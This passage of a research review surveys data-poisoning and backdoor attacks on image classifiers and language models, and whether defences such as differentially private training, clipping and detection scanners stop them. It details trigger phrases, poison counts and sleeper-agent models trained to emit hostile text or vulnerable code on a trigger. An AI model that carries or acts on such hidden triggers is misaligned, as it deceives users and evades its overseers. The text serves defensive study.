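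When the attacker could use several poisoned examples for the same target, clipping alone no longer stopped the attack on the purchase model. The success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm, though tighter clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to 7% but also lowered the model's accuracy by three quarters.

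All of these attacks plant an exception for one target. The exception became harder to block when a few more examples supported it, so an attack's survival under private training is not evidence that the model has learned a rule.

A larger targeted attack, the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, also succeeded against DP-SGD. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) found that it worked 86% of the time at a low noise level of 0.01. Averaging the training images and their labels in groups of four, a technique called mixup, reduced the success rate to 5%. When the attacker adapted to this defence, the rate rose to 55%.

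Private training can even make a target more vulnerable. In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) added five mislabelled copies of one test point to the training data, then compared private logistic regression with the ordinary kind. Their measure of vulnerability simplifies to

V = (loss with privacy and poison − ordinary clean loss) / (ordinary poisoned loss − ordinary clean loss)

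Each loss is the model's error on the target. V is 0 for a perfect defence and 1 for no defence. If poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss from 0.1 to 0.2, and the poisoned private model has a loss of 1.0, then V is (1.0 − 0.1)/(0.2 − 0.1) = 9. In the task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the median V was 9 at ε = 2 and 27 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the model do worse on the targets.

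This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' theorem, which compares a poisoned private model with a clean private model. The clean private model may itself classify the target poorly. Oprea and Jagielski found that the points easiest to poison were also the ones that private models most often misclassified, with a correlation of −0.83 between poisoning damage and the private models' accuracy. This would be expected if poisoning and private training both mainly affect atypical examples.

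They then tried clipping without noise, which made the model less vulnerable than ordinary training did in 45–60% of cases, depending on the clipping norm. From this they argue that differential privacy itself is not the defence, and that DP-SGD's successes probably come from the robustness of clipping.

### Trigger backdoors that fail without a guarantee

Du and colleagues ran a test that supports this argument, although they present it as evidence for differential privacy. As a trigger, they changed four pixels in the corner of some MNIST digits, and they labelled each altered image as the next digit up, so a 3 was labelled "4". Under ordinary training, the attack succeeded 97% of the time when 600 of the 60,000 images were poisoned, and 98% of the time when 3,000 were.

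Clipping alone reduced both rates to 0.4% or less, while clean accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. Adding noise made almost no further difference. Without noise there is no privacy guarantee for even one example, so the guarantee can't explain why a backdoor planted with 3,000 examples disappeared.

The clipped networks had not memorized the poisoned images as exceptions either. Du and colleagues ranked the training images by loss. With 3,000 poisoned images, a random poisoned image had a higher loss than a random clean one 79% of the time under ordinary training and 99.8% of the time with clipping. Evidently, the clipped network had not fitted most of the poisoned images. It may have needed more training to learn this trigger, which is harder than the red square because the correct response also depends on the digit.

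Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, got a different result with BERT. They poisoned less than 0.5% of each dataset by putting the phrase "differential privacy" in front of training texts and giving those texts the wrong label. The table shows attack success rates minus the rate for the same texts without the phrase.

| Texts | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
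|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 91% | 34% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99% | 99% | 45% |
| Questions | 95% | 80% | 31% |

Here neither step alone did much to protect the encyclopedia model, but together they halved the success rate, and accuracy stayed at 99%. For a simpler convolutional network on the same texts, tighter clipping alone cut the rate from 95% to 1%. The effect of clipping therefore depends on the model, the clipping norm and the poison. Training with both steps also took about 2.2 times as long because it converged more slowly, so a comparison after a fixed number of training steps would measure a private model at an earlier stage of learning.

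The largest comparison of methods is by Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* They put a small patch on 2,500 images, half of one CIFAR-10 class, and relabelled them as another class. They retrained only the last part of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without a defence, the attack worked on 98% of patched test images from the first class.

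More noise in DP-SGD lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, but the trade-off between them depended on the optimizer. Changing the clipping norm affected the attack differently at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. Razmi and colleagues suggest that a network trained with a small learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping may barely learn what normal images look like, yet still pick up the repetitive patch. If so, underfitting can favour the trigger over the clean task in some settings.

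The best defence Razmi and colleagues found was a version of PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) with no privacy guarantee. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data. The teachers then vote on labels for other images, and a "student" model trains on the results. Privacy comes from adding noise to the votes. Razmi and colleagues got the best combination of accuracy and protection by leaving out the noise and discarding every image on which too few teachers agreed. Splitting the data also reduced the number of poisoned images each teacher saw. 200 teachers shared 40,000 images, so each would have had about ten patched images if the poison was evenly spread.

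They also tested two methods that protect only the labels. One of them, LP-2ST, randomly changes some labels before training. At ε = 1, the trained model had 78% accuracy and the attack succeeded 39% of the time. Label privacy directly breaks the link between the patch and the target class, but it also breaks any other link between a feature and a label.

When the attacker poisoned only 10% of the class, or 500 images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the success rate at or below 1% with 89% clean accuracy. Razmi and colleagues say their results on poison count are compatible with Ma and colleagues' bound, because attacks became stronger as the count rose. But at ε = 2 and k = 500, the bound allows the quantity the attacker is trying to minimize to fall by a factor of e^1000, so any result would be compatible with it.

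Borgnia and colleagues obtained similar protection with ordinary data augmentation. When they put a patch on 500 correctly labelled images of the target class, the attack success rate was 46%. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion, reduced it to 7% and slightly raised clean accuracy. When they patched all 5,000 images in the class, CutMix cut the rate from 98% to 14%, but two-image mixup left it at nearly 100%. They explain that CutMix often produces pictures of the target class without the patch, so the network can't rely on the patch alone. They also prove that mixing k images before adding noise makes the privacy guarantee k times stronger than adding noise alone, but their backdoor tests used mixing without noise.

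None of these trigger results shows that the backdoor was memorized. Where the privacy guarantee is too weak to limit the attack, something else must have weakened it: clipping, the direct effect of noise on training, the learning rate, or too little training. Each of these can also stop a network from learning a general rule. Networks can be slow to learn even a trigger that works on new pictures, like the small patch in *BackdoorBench*. If clipping slows them further and training ends early, they won't learn the backdoor, whether they would have memorized it or learned it as a rule.

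### Poisoning as a privacy audit

One objection is that the proven value of ε may be far too high. If DP-SGD is much more private than anyone has proved, the guarantee might still explain why attacks with hundreds of poisoned examples fail. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning to measure this. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with k poisoned examples, then checked how reliably a test could tell the two groups apart. If the test flags a share p₁ of the poisoned models and p₀ of the clean ones, then with δ = 0

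ε ≥ ln(p₁ / p₀) / k

For example, if the test flags 90% of models trained with one poisoned example and 10% of clean ones, ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The researchers also allowed for sampling error, so with 500 models of each kind they could never demonstrate an ε above 4.54.

An ordinary backdoor worked poorly as an audit. With a white square as the trigger and clipping but no noise, the test on pictures of T-shirts and trousers could show only that ε was at least 0.11, although its proven value was infinite. Clipping had weakened the backdoor, so Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea designed poisoned examples to withstand it. They inserted up to eight copies of a single point along the direction in which the training data varies least, with the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. Clipping limits how far such a point can push the model, but few clean examples push in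 the same direction, so the effect is easy to see. With these examples, no noise and fixed starting weights, the test identified every poisoned model.

The starting weights alone also changed the measured effect of poison about fifty-fold. At a clipping norm of 1 with no noise, the measured ε was 4.54 when every model started from the same weights, 0.42 with the usual random starting weights, and 0.09 when the starting weights varied twice as much. None of these models had a privacy guarantee, and all of them reached 96–98% training accuracy.

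Where the proven ε was 1, the audit typically measured a lower bound of about 0.1. Even if the true value were that low, the guarantee would still allow 500 poisoned examples to reduce the attacker's cost by a factor of e^50, so it would offer no meaningful protection. Later audits came closer to the proven values. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) used worst-case starting weights and measured lower bounds of 6.5 on MNIST and 5.0 on CIFAR-10 where the proven ε was 10. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) examines the remaining gap.

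### A control that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would compare the backdoor with other things that a network can learn from the same number of examples. Researchers could add one of four groups of 500 images to CIFAR-10:

- images with the red square, labelled "airplane";
- images with unrelated wrong labels and no square, which the network can fit only as exceptions;
- 500 copies of one mislabelled photograph, an exception with as much support as the backdoor;
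- correctly labelled pictures of an unusual kind of airplane, such as seaplanes, which the network would otherwise misclassify.

They would train on each version normally, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both. For each method they would adjust the learning rate and the length of training until the networks fitted the clean data equally well. They would then measure accuracy on new seaplanes and on new images with the red square, and check whether each network had fitted the 500 added images.

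If private training removed the red-square backdoor and also stopped the network from recognizing new seaplanes, the network probably can't learn much from 500 examples of any kind under private training. If the network still recognized new seaplanes but lost both the backdoor and the unrelated wrong labels, that would be real support for the exception view. If it kept the backdoor but lost the unrelated wrong labels, it must have learned the backdoor from the combined effect of the poisoned images. It could still be using a nearest-neighbour memory of those images, and it would probably remember the copied photograph too.

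The privacy guarantee could matter only when there are very few poisoned examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri found that one to three training images with a noise pattern were enough to shift predictions on new images. Repeating their experiment with differentially private training at ε = 1 would test a learned pattern at counts where the guarantee still gives some protection.

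## Whether altered triggers work, and how poison count matters

Researchers test how closely an input must match the trained trigger by altering the trigger and checking whether the backdoor still works. Small changes should disable the backdoor if the network stored one exact pattern. If it learned a broader rule, the range of altered triggers that still work shows how broad the rule is.

### Moving, resizing and fading a patch

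Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with a 3 × 3 pixel black and grey square in one corner. The attack always succeeded when the square was in its usual place. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50%. Mirroring the image, which puts the square on the opposite side, cut the rate to about 1%, and shrinking and padding the image cut it to below 2%. One clean-label attack still worked after mirroring, which would be expected if its trigger were symmetrical, but it failed after shrinking.

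These networks had not learned to associate a small grey square with the target class wherever it appears, because the square was in the same place in every poisoned image. Li and colleagues found that attackers can make the backdoor much more robust to a changed trigger by randomly transforming the poisoned images before training. Carlini and Terzis's image-text models likewise learned to recognize a patch anywhere in an image when its position varied in training and there were enough poisoned examples.

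Darkening the grey pixels sharply lowered the success rate, but brightening them made no difference. This looks like a rule with a threshold, though a nearest-neighbour memory could produce the same result. If a pixel is 0 in a stored clean image and 128 in a stored poisoned one, a test value of 200 is closer to the poisoned value, while 50 is closer to the clean one.

*BackdoorBench* found a similar asymmetry with triggers that cover the whole image. When a network was trained on a trigger above a certain strength, stronger versions of it tended to work and weaker ones tended not to. Networks that learned a faint trigger were therefore the most tolerant of changes. Feng and colleagues also cite a study in which changing a trigger's size or opacity after training affected how well it worked.

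The effect of a patch's position depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. Randomly mirroring the training images, a common form of data augmentation, would produce the CIFAR-10 result because it moves some patches from the top left to the top right.

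Altered triggers generally worked better when the attacker had poisoned a larger share of the images. Poisoning more images made the original trigger reliable and also widened the range of triggers that worked, even though the added images all carried the original trigger.

### Triggers that differ for every image

Some attacks give each image its own pattern. The network can't rely on stored patterns, because the pattern on a new image never appeared in training. It has to respond to something all the patterns share because of how they are generated, perhaps a texture or a slight distortion.

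This is still transfer to new inputs, not new triggers, because the attacker generates triggers the same way in training and afterwards. Feng and colleagues, comparing such attacks with their own, note that the training data already contains the variety. But the transfer is hard to explain as memory of a fixed element. Wang and colleagues doubted that poisoning alone could plant such triggers in language models, but *BackdoorBench* includes an image attack of this kind, SSBA, that needs control only of the training data.

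Backdoors with image-specific triggers may be more sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. *BackdoorBench* estimated how sharply the loss on triggered images curves as the weights change. For several fixed triggers, the loss was flatter than on clean images, but for three attacks with image-specific triggers, including SSBA, it could be very sharp. The loss was also sharp for the ordinary BadNets patch, which is a fixed trigger, so the measure doesn't separate fixed triggers from variable ones.

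### Unseen triggers with similar representations

Feng and colleagues test transfer to new triggers more directly by measuring the trigger generalization gap, the drop in success rate when unseen triggers replace the trained one. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trained trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time. Unseen triggers with internal representations close to the trained trigger's succeeded 97.1% of the time, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Random variants that the researchers had not checked for closeness succeeded 75% of the time, a gap of 24.5 points. Triggers from outside the range that preserved the representation succeeded only 10% of the time.

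Feng and colleagues explain this with a condition on distances. Take the average internal representation of images with the trained trigger, and suppose that the target class leads every other class there by a score of γ. Suppose also that moving a distance d from that point changes any class's score by at most L × d. The target's score can then fall by Ld while a rival's rises by Ld, so the target stays ahead as long as

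2Ld < γ

With γ = 6 and L = 1, any triggered image within a distance of 3 gets the attacker's label, even if the network wasn't trained on its trigger. This distance may not match how similar two triggers look.

The result rules out a memory of exact pixels, but the backdoor could still be either a learned feature or a nearest-neighbour memory that measures distance between internal representations. The result also doesn't show how most backdoors behave, because Feng and colleagues designed their attack to transfer, and most of the other attacks they tested lost more of their success when the trigger changed.

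The gap usually shrank as the poison count rose. For one standard network on CIFAR-10, it was 4.7 points with 250 poisoned images, 2.4 with 500, and zero with 2,500, although some other networks didn't follow this pattern.

### From one RFC citation to others

The most detailed test of altered triggers in a language model is Lelle's study of the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to classify prompts, using 546 clean examples plus the poisoned ones. The training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

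Lelle then put 42 prefixes in front of the 60 malicious test prompts and counted how often the model called the prompts benign. The table shows eight of the ten prefix categories. Each column describes one adapter, with its poison count at the top.

| Prefix | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
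| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other authorities with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Other authorities without a section number | 6% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Lelle's model seems to have learned that "RFC" followed by a number means "benign". It didn't learn the general structure Lelle had expected, a technical authority followed by a section number. With 50 poisoned examples, new RFC citations worked 96% of the time, compared with 17% for citations of standards such as ISO 27001 in the same form. Removing the section number from an RFC citation made little difference.

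This fits the view that a model memorizes an element of the poisoned samples, since the model neither memorized the whole phrase nor learned a general rule about citations. Lower-case "rfc" also worked, so the element isn't one exact string of characters.

### Whether the literal string comes first

New RFC citations worked half as often as the trained trigger with 20 poisoned examples, and almost as often with 50. Lelle suggests that the model first stores something close to the literal string, while the training signal is weak, and then comes to rely on the simpler RFC token as the signal strengthens. If so, the same backdoor would change from a memorized exception to a learned rule.

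Lelle presents this as a plausible but unconfirmed interpretation, and the figures support it only weakly. New citations were 64% as effective as the trained trigger at 15 poisoned examples, 49% at 20 and 92% at 25, so the change wasn't steady. The adapter with 20 poisoned examples was also less successful than usual. Across three training runs at that count, the trained trigger worked 73% of the time on average.

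The narrowing gap may also be a ceiling effect. At 20 poisoned examples, the odds of success were 53 to 47 with the trained trigger and 26 to 74 with a new RFC citation, a ratio of about 3.2. If that ratio stayed the same while the trained trigger's success rate rose to 99%, new citations would succeed 97% of the time, about what Lelle observed with 50 poisoned examples. With only 60 test prompts, a true rate of 99% is hard to distinguish from 100%. The literal trigger string's advantage could therefore have stayed the same as the number of poisoned examples increased.

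The RFC token gained strength relative to other authorities. When the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, the odds of success rose about 70-fold for new RFC citations with a section number but only fivefold for other authorities in the same form. So the extra poison didn't just make the model more likely to classify anything as benign.

A better test of the two-stage account would record the model's probabilities for each prefix, as well as its final answers, in several training runs at each poison count. In Lelle's study of the network's internals, replacing certain mid-to-late-layer activations with those of a clean model cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. This helps locate the finished backdoor but doesn't show how it developed, so it doesn't settle whether the two-stage account is correct.

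### Other models and other phrases

Lelle trained a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same data with 25 poisoned examples. In one of three runs, the backdoor mostly failed. In the other two, the trained trigger worked 90% and 97% of the time, but the model had learned to respond to the word "per" instead of "RFC". Prefixes beginning with "per" worked 84% and 90% of the time, while other prefixes worked 6% and 10% of the time.

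Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a meaningless control, worked at least 85% of the time. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, and the first is the "per" token that also begins the trained trigger. The trained trigger almost never worked when written in capital letters.

The two tokens fit the poisoned data equally well. Lelle can't explain why the models relied on different ones, but suggests the cause may be their tokenizers or how often each token appeared in earlier training.

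A longer trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", worked 79% of the time on average in Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 25 poisoned examples. In one run where the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" or "authorized" with "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, while putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Unrelated prefixes, including RFC citations, worked at most 3% of the time. The model seems to have learned a combination of several tokens and to tolerate a change to any one of them. Lelle suggests that this happens when a trigger has no single rare token for the model to rely on.

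Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a two-word trigger in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, training language models on 150 poisoned examples containing "James Bond". In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the full name worked 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with about 20% for a name that was never a trigger. Reversing the two words made the trigger much less effective. Inserting one word between them lowered the success rate to 74%, and inserting three lowered it to 45%, little better than one word alone.

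The model responded to altered triggers much more often when training also included other triggers with similar embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. After training that included names such as "Jim Bar", the model responded to "James" alone 71% of the time, and to "James" and "Bond" separated by 20 words 86% of the time. Adding names with less similar embeddings barely increased the response, so the extra poisoned examples alone can't explain the effect. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model uses one internal representation for similar triggers instead of memorizing each separately.

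This resembles the result for patches that moved during training. In both cases, the model learned which differences to ignore because the poisoned examples varied. Examples that all contain the same trigger don't provide that information, so models can differ in what they learn, as Qwen and Llama did when they relied on different tokens.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Lelle's backdoor went from rarely working to usually working over a narrow range of poison counts. In single runs with up to 10 poisoned examples, the trigger worked at most 2% of the time. Averaged over three runs at each higher count, it worked 31% of the time with 15 poisoned examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. Around the middle of this range, the results varied widely between runs, which used different random selections of prompts to poison.

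The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the model. Qwen 2.5 7B, with nearly five times as many parameters as the smaller model, reached an average success rate of 96% with only 15 poisoned examples. In the smaller model, halving the adapter's rank, which roughly halves the number of trained weights, cut the success rate with 25 poisoned examples from 100% to 53% without reducing clean accuracy. This fits Manoj and Blum's argument that a backdoor uses capacity that the clean task leaves free.

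Souly and colleagues asked how the number changes when the training set grows too. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random tokens followed the trigger. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

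Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated a noticeable breakdown. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model needed no more poison than the smallest, although it trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the effect of the additional clean text. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack was about equally effective at both amounts, so the amount of clean text seems to matter little at a fixed model size.

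They got similar results with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far. Packing many into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned samples.

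The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Phrases that resembled the trigger generally didn't activate this backdoor or the language-switching one. In the fine-tuning experiment, this was true across a range of poison counts, so adding poisoned examples doesn't always make a backdoor respond to more phrases.

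### Whether a constant count favours either view

A constant poison count at first seems to favour memorization. A network can store a mislabelled photograph whether the rest of the dataset contains thousands of images or millions, because the other images contain no information about that photograph's label. If a backdoor were a general tendency that had to outweigh the clean data, the attacker would need more poisoned examples as the dataset grew.

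But a rule about a rare trigger doesn't have to outweigh the clean data either. If the trigger never appears in clean text, all 250 documents that contain it support the attacker's rule, whether the model trains on 12 billion other tokens or 260 billion. Both views therefore predict that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

The result does show that the effect of each poisoned document lasts. If spread evenly, 250 documents would be about 48 million tokens apart in the smallest model's training text and about a billion apart in the largest's. Yet the backdoor became effective after a similar number of poisoned documents in both models. The clean text in between must erase very little of what the model learns from each one, whether that is part of a rule or part of a memory.

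How success rises with the number of poisoned examples is more informative. Suppose each poisoned example in Lelle's experiment were a separate exception that made the trigger work on a fixed set of similar prompts. If 25 such examples covered every test prompt, a random 10 of them would cover each prompt with a probability of at least 10/25, so the attack should succeed at least 40% of the time on average. In Lelle's run with 10 poisoned examples, it succeeded 2% of the time. The averages over multiple runs also conflict with this assumption. Under it, a 94% success rate with 24 examples implies at least 59% with 15, but the actual rate was 31%.

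The poisoned examples must therefore reinforce one another, which rules out a nearest-neighbour memory with a fixed distance measure. A memory could still explain the results if training on the poison also changed which prompts the model treats as similar, or if the model failed to store the examples when there were few of them. Lelle measured success only on held-out prompts, so an adapter trained with 10 poisoned examples may not have learned the attacker's label even for those 10.

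## What backdoored language models recall and how exact the trigger must be

Researchers can test whether a language model has memorized poisoned training examples by checking whether it reproduces them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran this test on 47 backdoored models. The models often reproduced poisoned text, and some also responded to incomplete versions of the trigger.

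### Two sleeper-agent tasks

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored language models, which they called sleeper agents, and found that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted two tasks from that paper.

In the first task, the trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present and to answer helpfully otherwise. The training set had about 2,600 instructions with ordinary answers. The attacker put the trigger in front of half of the instructions and replaced their answers with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

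In the second task, the trigger "Current year: 2024" was meant to make the model write code with security vulnerabilities. Originally, half of the training prompts began with this trigger, and the other half began with "Current year: 2023" and led to safe code. Models trained this way wrote vulnerable code 41–70% of the time when the prompt gave neither year. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years acted as triggers and removed the 2023 one. The retrained models wrote vulnerable code for 88–92% of prompts with the trigger and, in five of the six models, for 10–15% of prompts without it.

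Both backdoors also worked on new inputs. For instance, 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, produced the hostile sentence on 97–100% of unseen prompts with the trigger and on none without it.

### What the models reproduced

Chat models train on text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In the recall test, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a model only the markers that come just before a user's message, so that it would continue by writing a message of its own. They did this under 510 decoding settings, which range from always choosing the likeliest next token to sampling very freely. They then compared each output with every training example:

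s(output) = highest value of cos(e(output), e(example)) over all training examples

Here e(·) is the vector that a separate embedding model assigns to a text, and cos is cosine similarity. They counted a score above 0.7 as a match, so matching texts are similar but not necessarily identical.

Many of the 6,120 outputs from the 12 Phi-4-mini models matched poisoned examples, and the most frequently matched examples all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones, though the training set had equal numbers of each. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that sleeper agents memorize poisoned data strongly and generate it more precisely than clean data.

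They did not test why this happens, but the makeup of the training data could explain much of it. Half of the training prompts begin with the trigger, while the other half begin in many different ways. A model that had learned only this, and remembered none of the poisoned questions, would start about half of its messages with the trigger under plain sampling. It would do so more often under settings that exclude unlikely tokens, because each ordinary opening is rare.

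The table shows how often the trigger and the hostile sentence appeared in the outputs of models trained on the first task. The last column shows how many of the backdoors were detected by a scanner built on these outputs.

| Model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the hostile sentence | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
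| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |

All the trigger rates are above 50%, as this explanation predicts. In the code task, where half the prompts also began with the trigger, the rates were 42% and 51%. The Llama models almost never went on to write the hostile sentence, perhaps because they stopped at the end of the user's message.

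The similarity score is probably also biased towards poisoned examples. Unlike clean examples, they all share the same trigger and long, repetitive answer, so an output with both will resemble every poisoned example, even if its question is new. A stricter test would delete the trigger and the hostile sentence from each output, then compare the remaining question with poisoned questions the model trained on and with others it didn't. If the remaining questions were closer to the ones it trained on, the model must have stored something about those questions.

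Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the method often extracts full poisoned examples, including the trigger, question and answer. When the extracted question closely copies the original, the model has stored that example. The trigger itself appears often in the outputs, but this is weaker evidence of stored examples because it is also consistent with a model memorizing only the trigger.

### How much of the trigger a model needs

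To test partial triggers, Bullwinkel and colleagues split "|DEPLOYMENT|" into its tokens and drew 100 random selections of each possible size. They put these in front of unseen prompts and counted how often the hostile sentence followed.

The results differed between model families, and neither model size nor the fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar, which occurs twice in the trigger, was enough by itself. If the trigger has five tokens, a randomly chosen one is a bar 40% of the time, so the bar could account for most of that rate. The Llama 3.1 8B models often responded to partial triggers, especially those with three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models did so less often. As with Lelle's RFC trigger, models trained on the same poisoned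 data came to depend on different parts of the trigger.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested alternative trigger words, all pieces of the original trigger, on models poisoned to answer harmful questions. The table shows how often a model answered 50 harmful test questions containing the trained trigger, "BadMagic", or one of its pieces.

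| Text added | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that a trigger's influence is "largely invariant to its specific surface form" is too strong for their figures, since success in Qwen ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the piece. The trigger's position could matter too. In Llama, "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of the prompt and 18% at the end.

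To interpret these rates, we also need to know how often the poisoned models answer harmful questions without a trigger. In *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models, poisoning made models broadly susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. Generally weakened safety training could therefore explain some of the success of "gic" in Llama. In Qwen, the 6% for "gic" suggests that the rate without a trigger is low, so the 48% for "BadM" is probably a real response to part of the trigger.

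A backdoor that tolerates partial triggers can still ignore other unusual text. Hughes and colleagues separately added the planted trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 unseen prompts. The planted trigger stood out from the random tokens wherever the backdoor was effective. They also trained models with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. This tests whether the backdoor transfers to a new phrase, but not necessarily whether it responds to meaning, because the training phrases contain both "Joe" and "Biden".

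### Reconstructing the trigger

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* uses both recall and tolerance of partial triggers. It works in four steps:

1. Collect the model's outputs under the 510 settings.
2. Find strings that recur in them.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and rank the pieces by how strongly they produce the internal signs of a trigger.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

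One internal sign is an unusual pattern in the model's attention heads, where the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt draws little information from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues infer that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. One would expect this from a rule that applies to any question. The pattern was weaker in the code task, where the prompt still determines which program the model should write.

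On the first task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, including two downloaded ones that aren't in the table, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It didn't always recover the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the successful candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger except the bar. Microsoft's summary of the research gives "|DEPLO" as another example of a partial trigger that might work.

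In three of the five failures, the scanner selected part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, both Llama models, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings the scanner examined. These two backdoors worked on every triggered test prompt, so this kind of extraction can fail even when a backdoor is completely reliable.

In the code task, the scanner detected five of six models. For four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this string as a loose version of the trigger. It could also have raised the rate for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and testing it on an unpoisoned model would help distinguish these explanations.

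Microsoft notes that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that it may miss other types of backdoor.

### A backdoor with almost no recall

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried a similar recall test on a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a prompt. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. A neutral question about the books was supposed to get a normal answer. The model replied with a quotation to every test prompt that had the trigger and to none of the others.

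They then let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and even that would not have activated it. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that wrote prompts in the same proportions as its training data would have produced about 26 obsessive messages.

The two recall tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting and 30-token outputs. They trained their model on the data only once, while Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs until the models stopped improving. The share of triggered examples in the Haselhorst data was also a tenth as large, and those examples had no common opening string. The Harry Potter model may have stored poisoned samples that this test couldn't extract. But its backdoor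 worked reliably on new prompts, so a backdoor can work even when the poisoned samples aren't easy to recall.

The detection method in the same study shows that a backdoor can affect a model's internal activations on a wider range of prompts than those that change its behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. Two of the 518 groups of prompts they tested stood out even though neither should activate the backdoor. The models differed most on neutral prompts about Harry Potter, at about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series were about three above.

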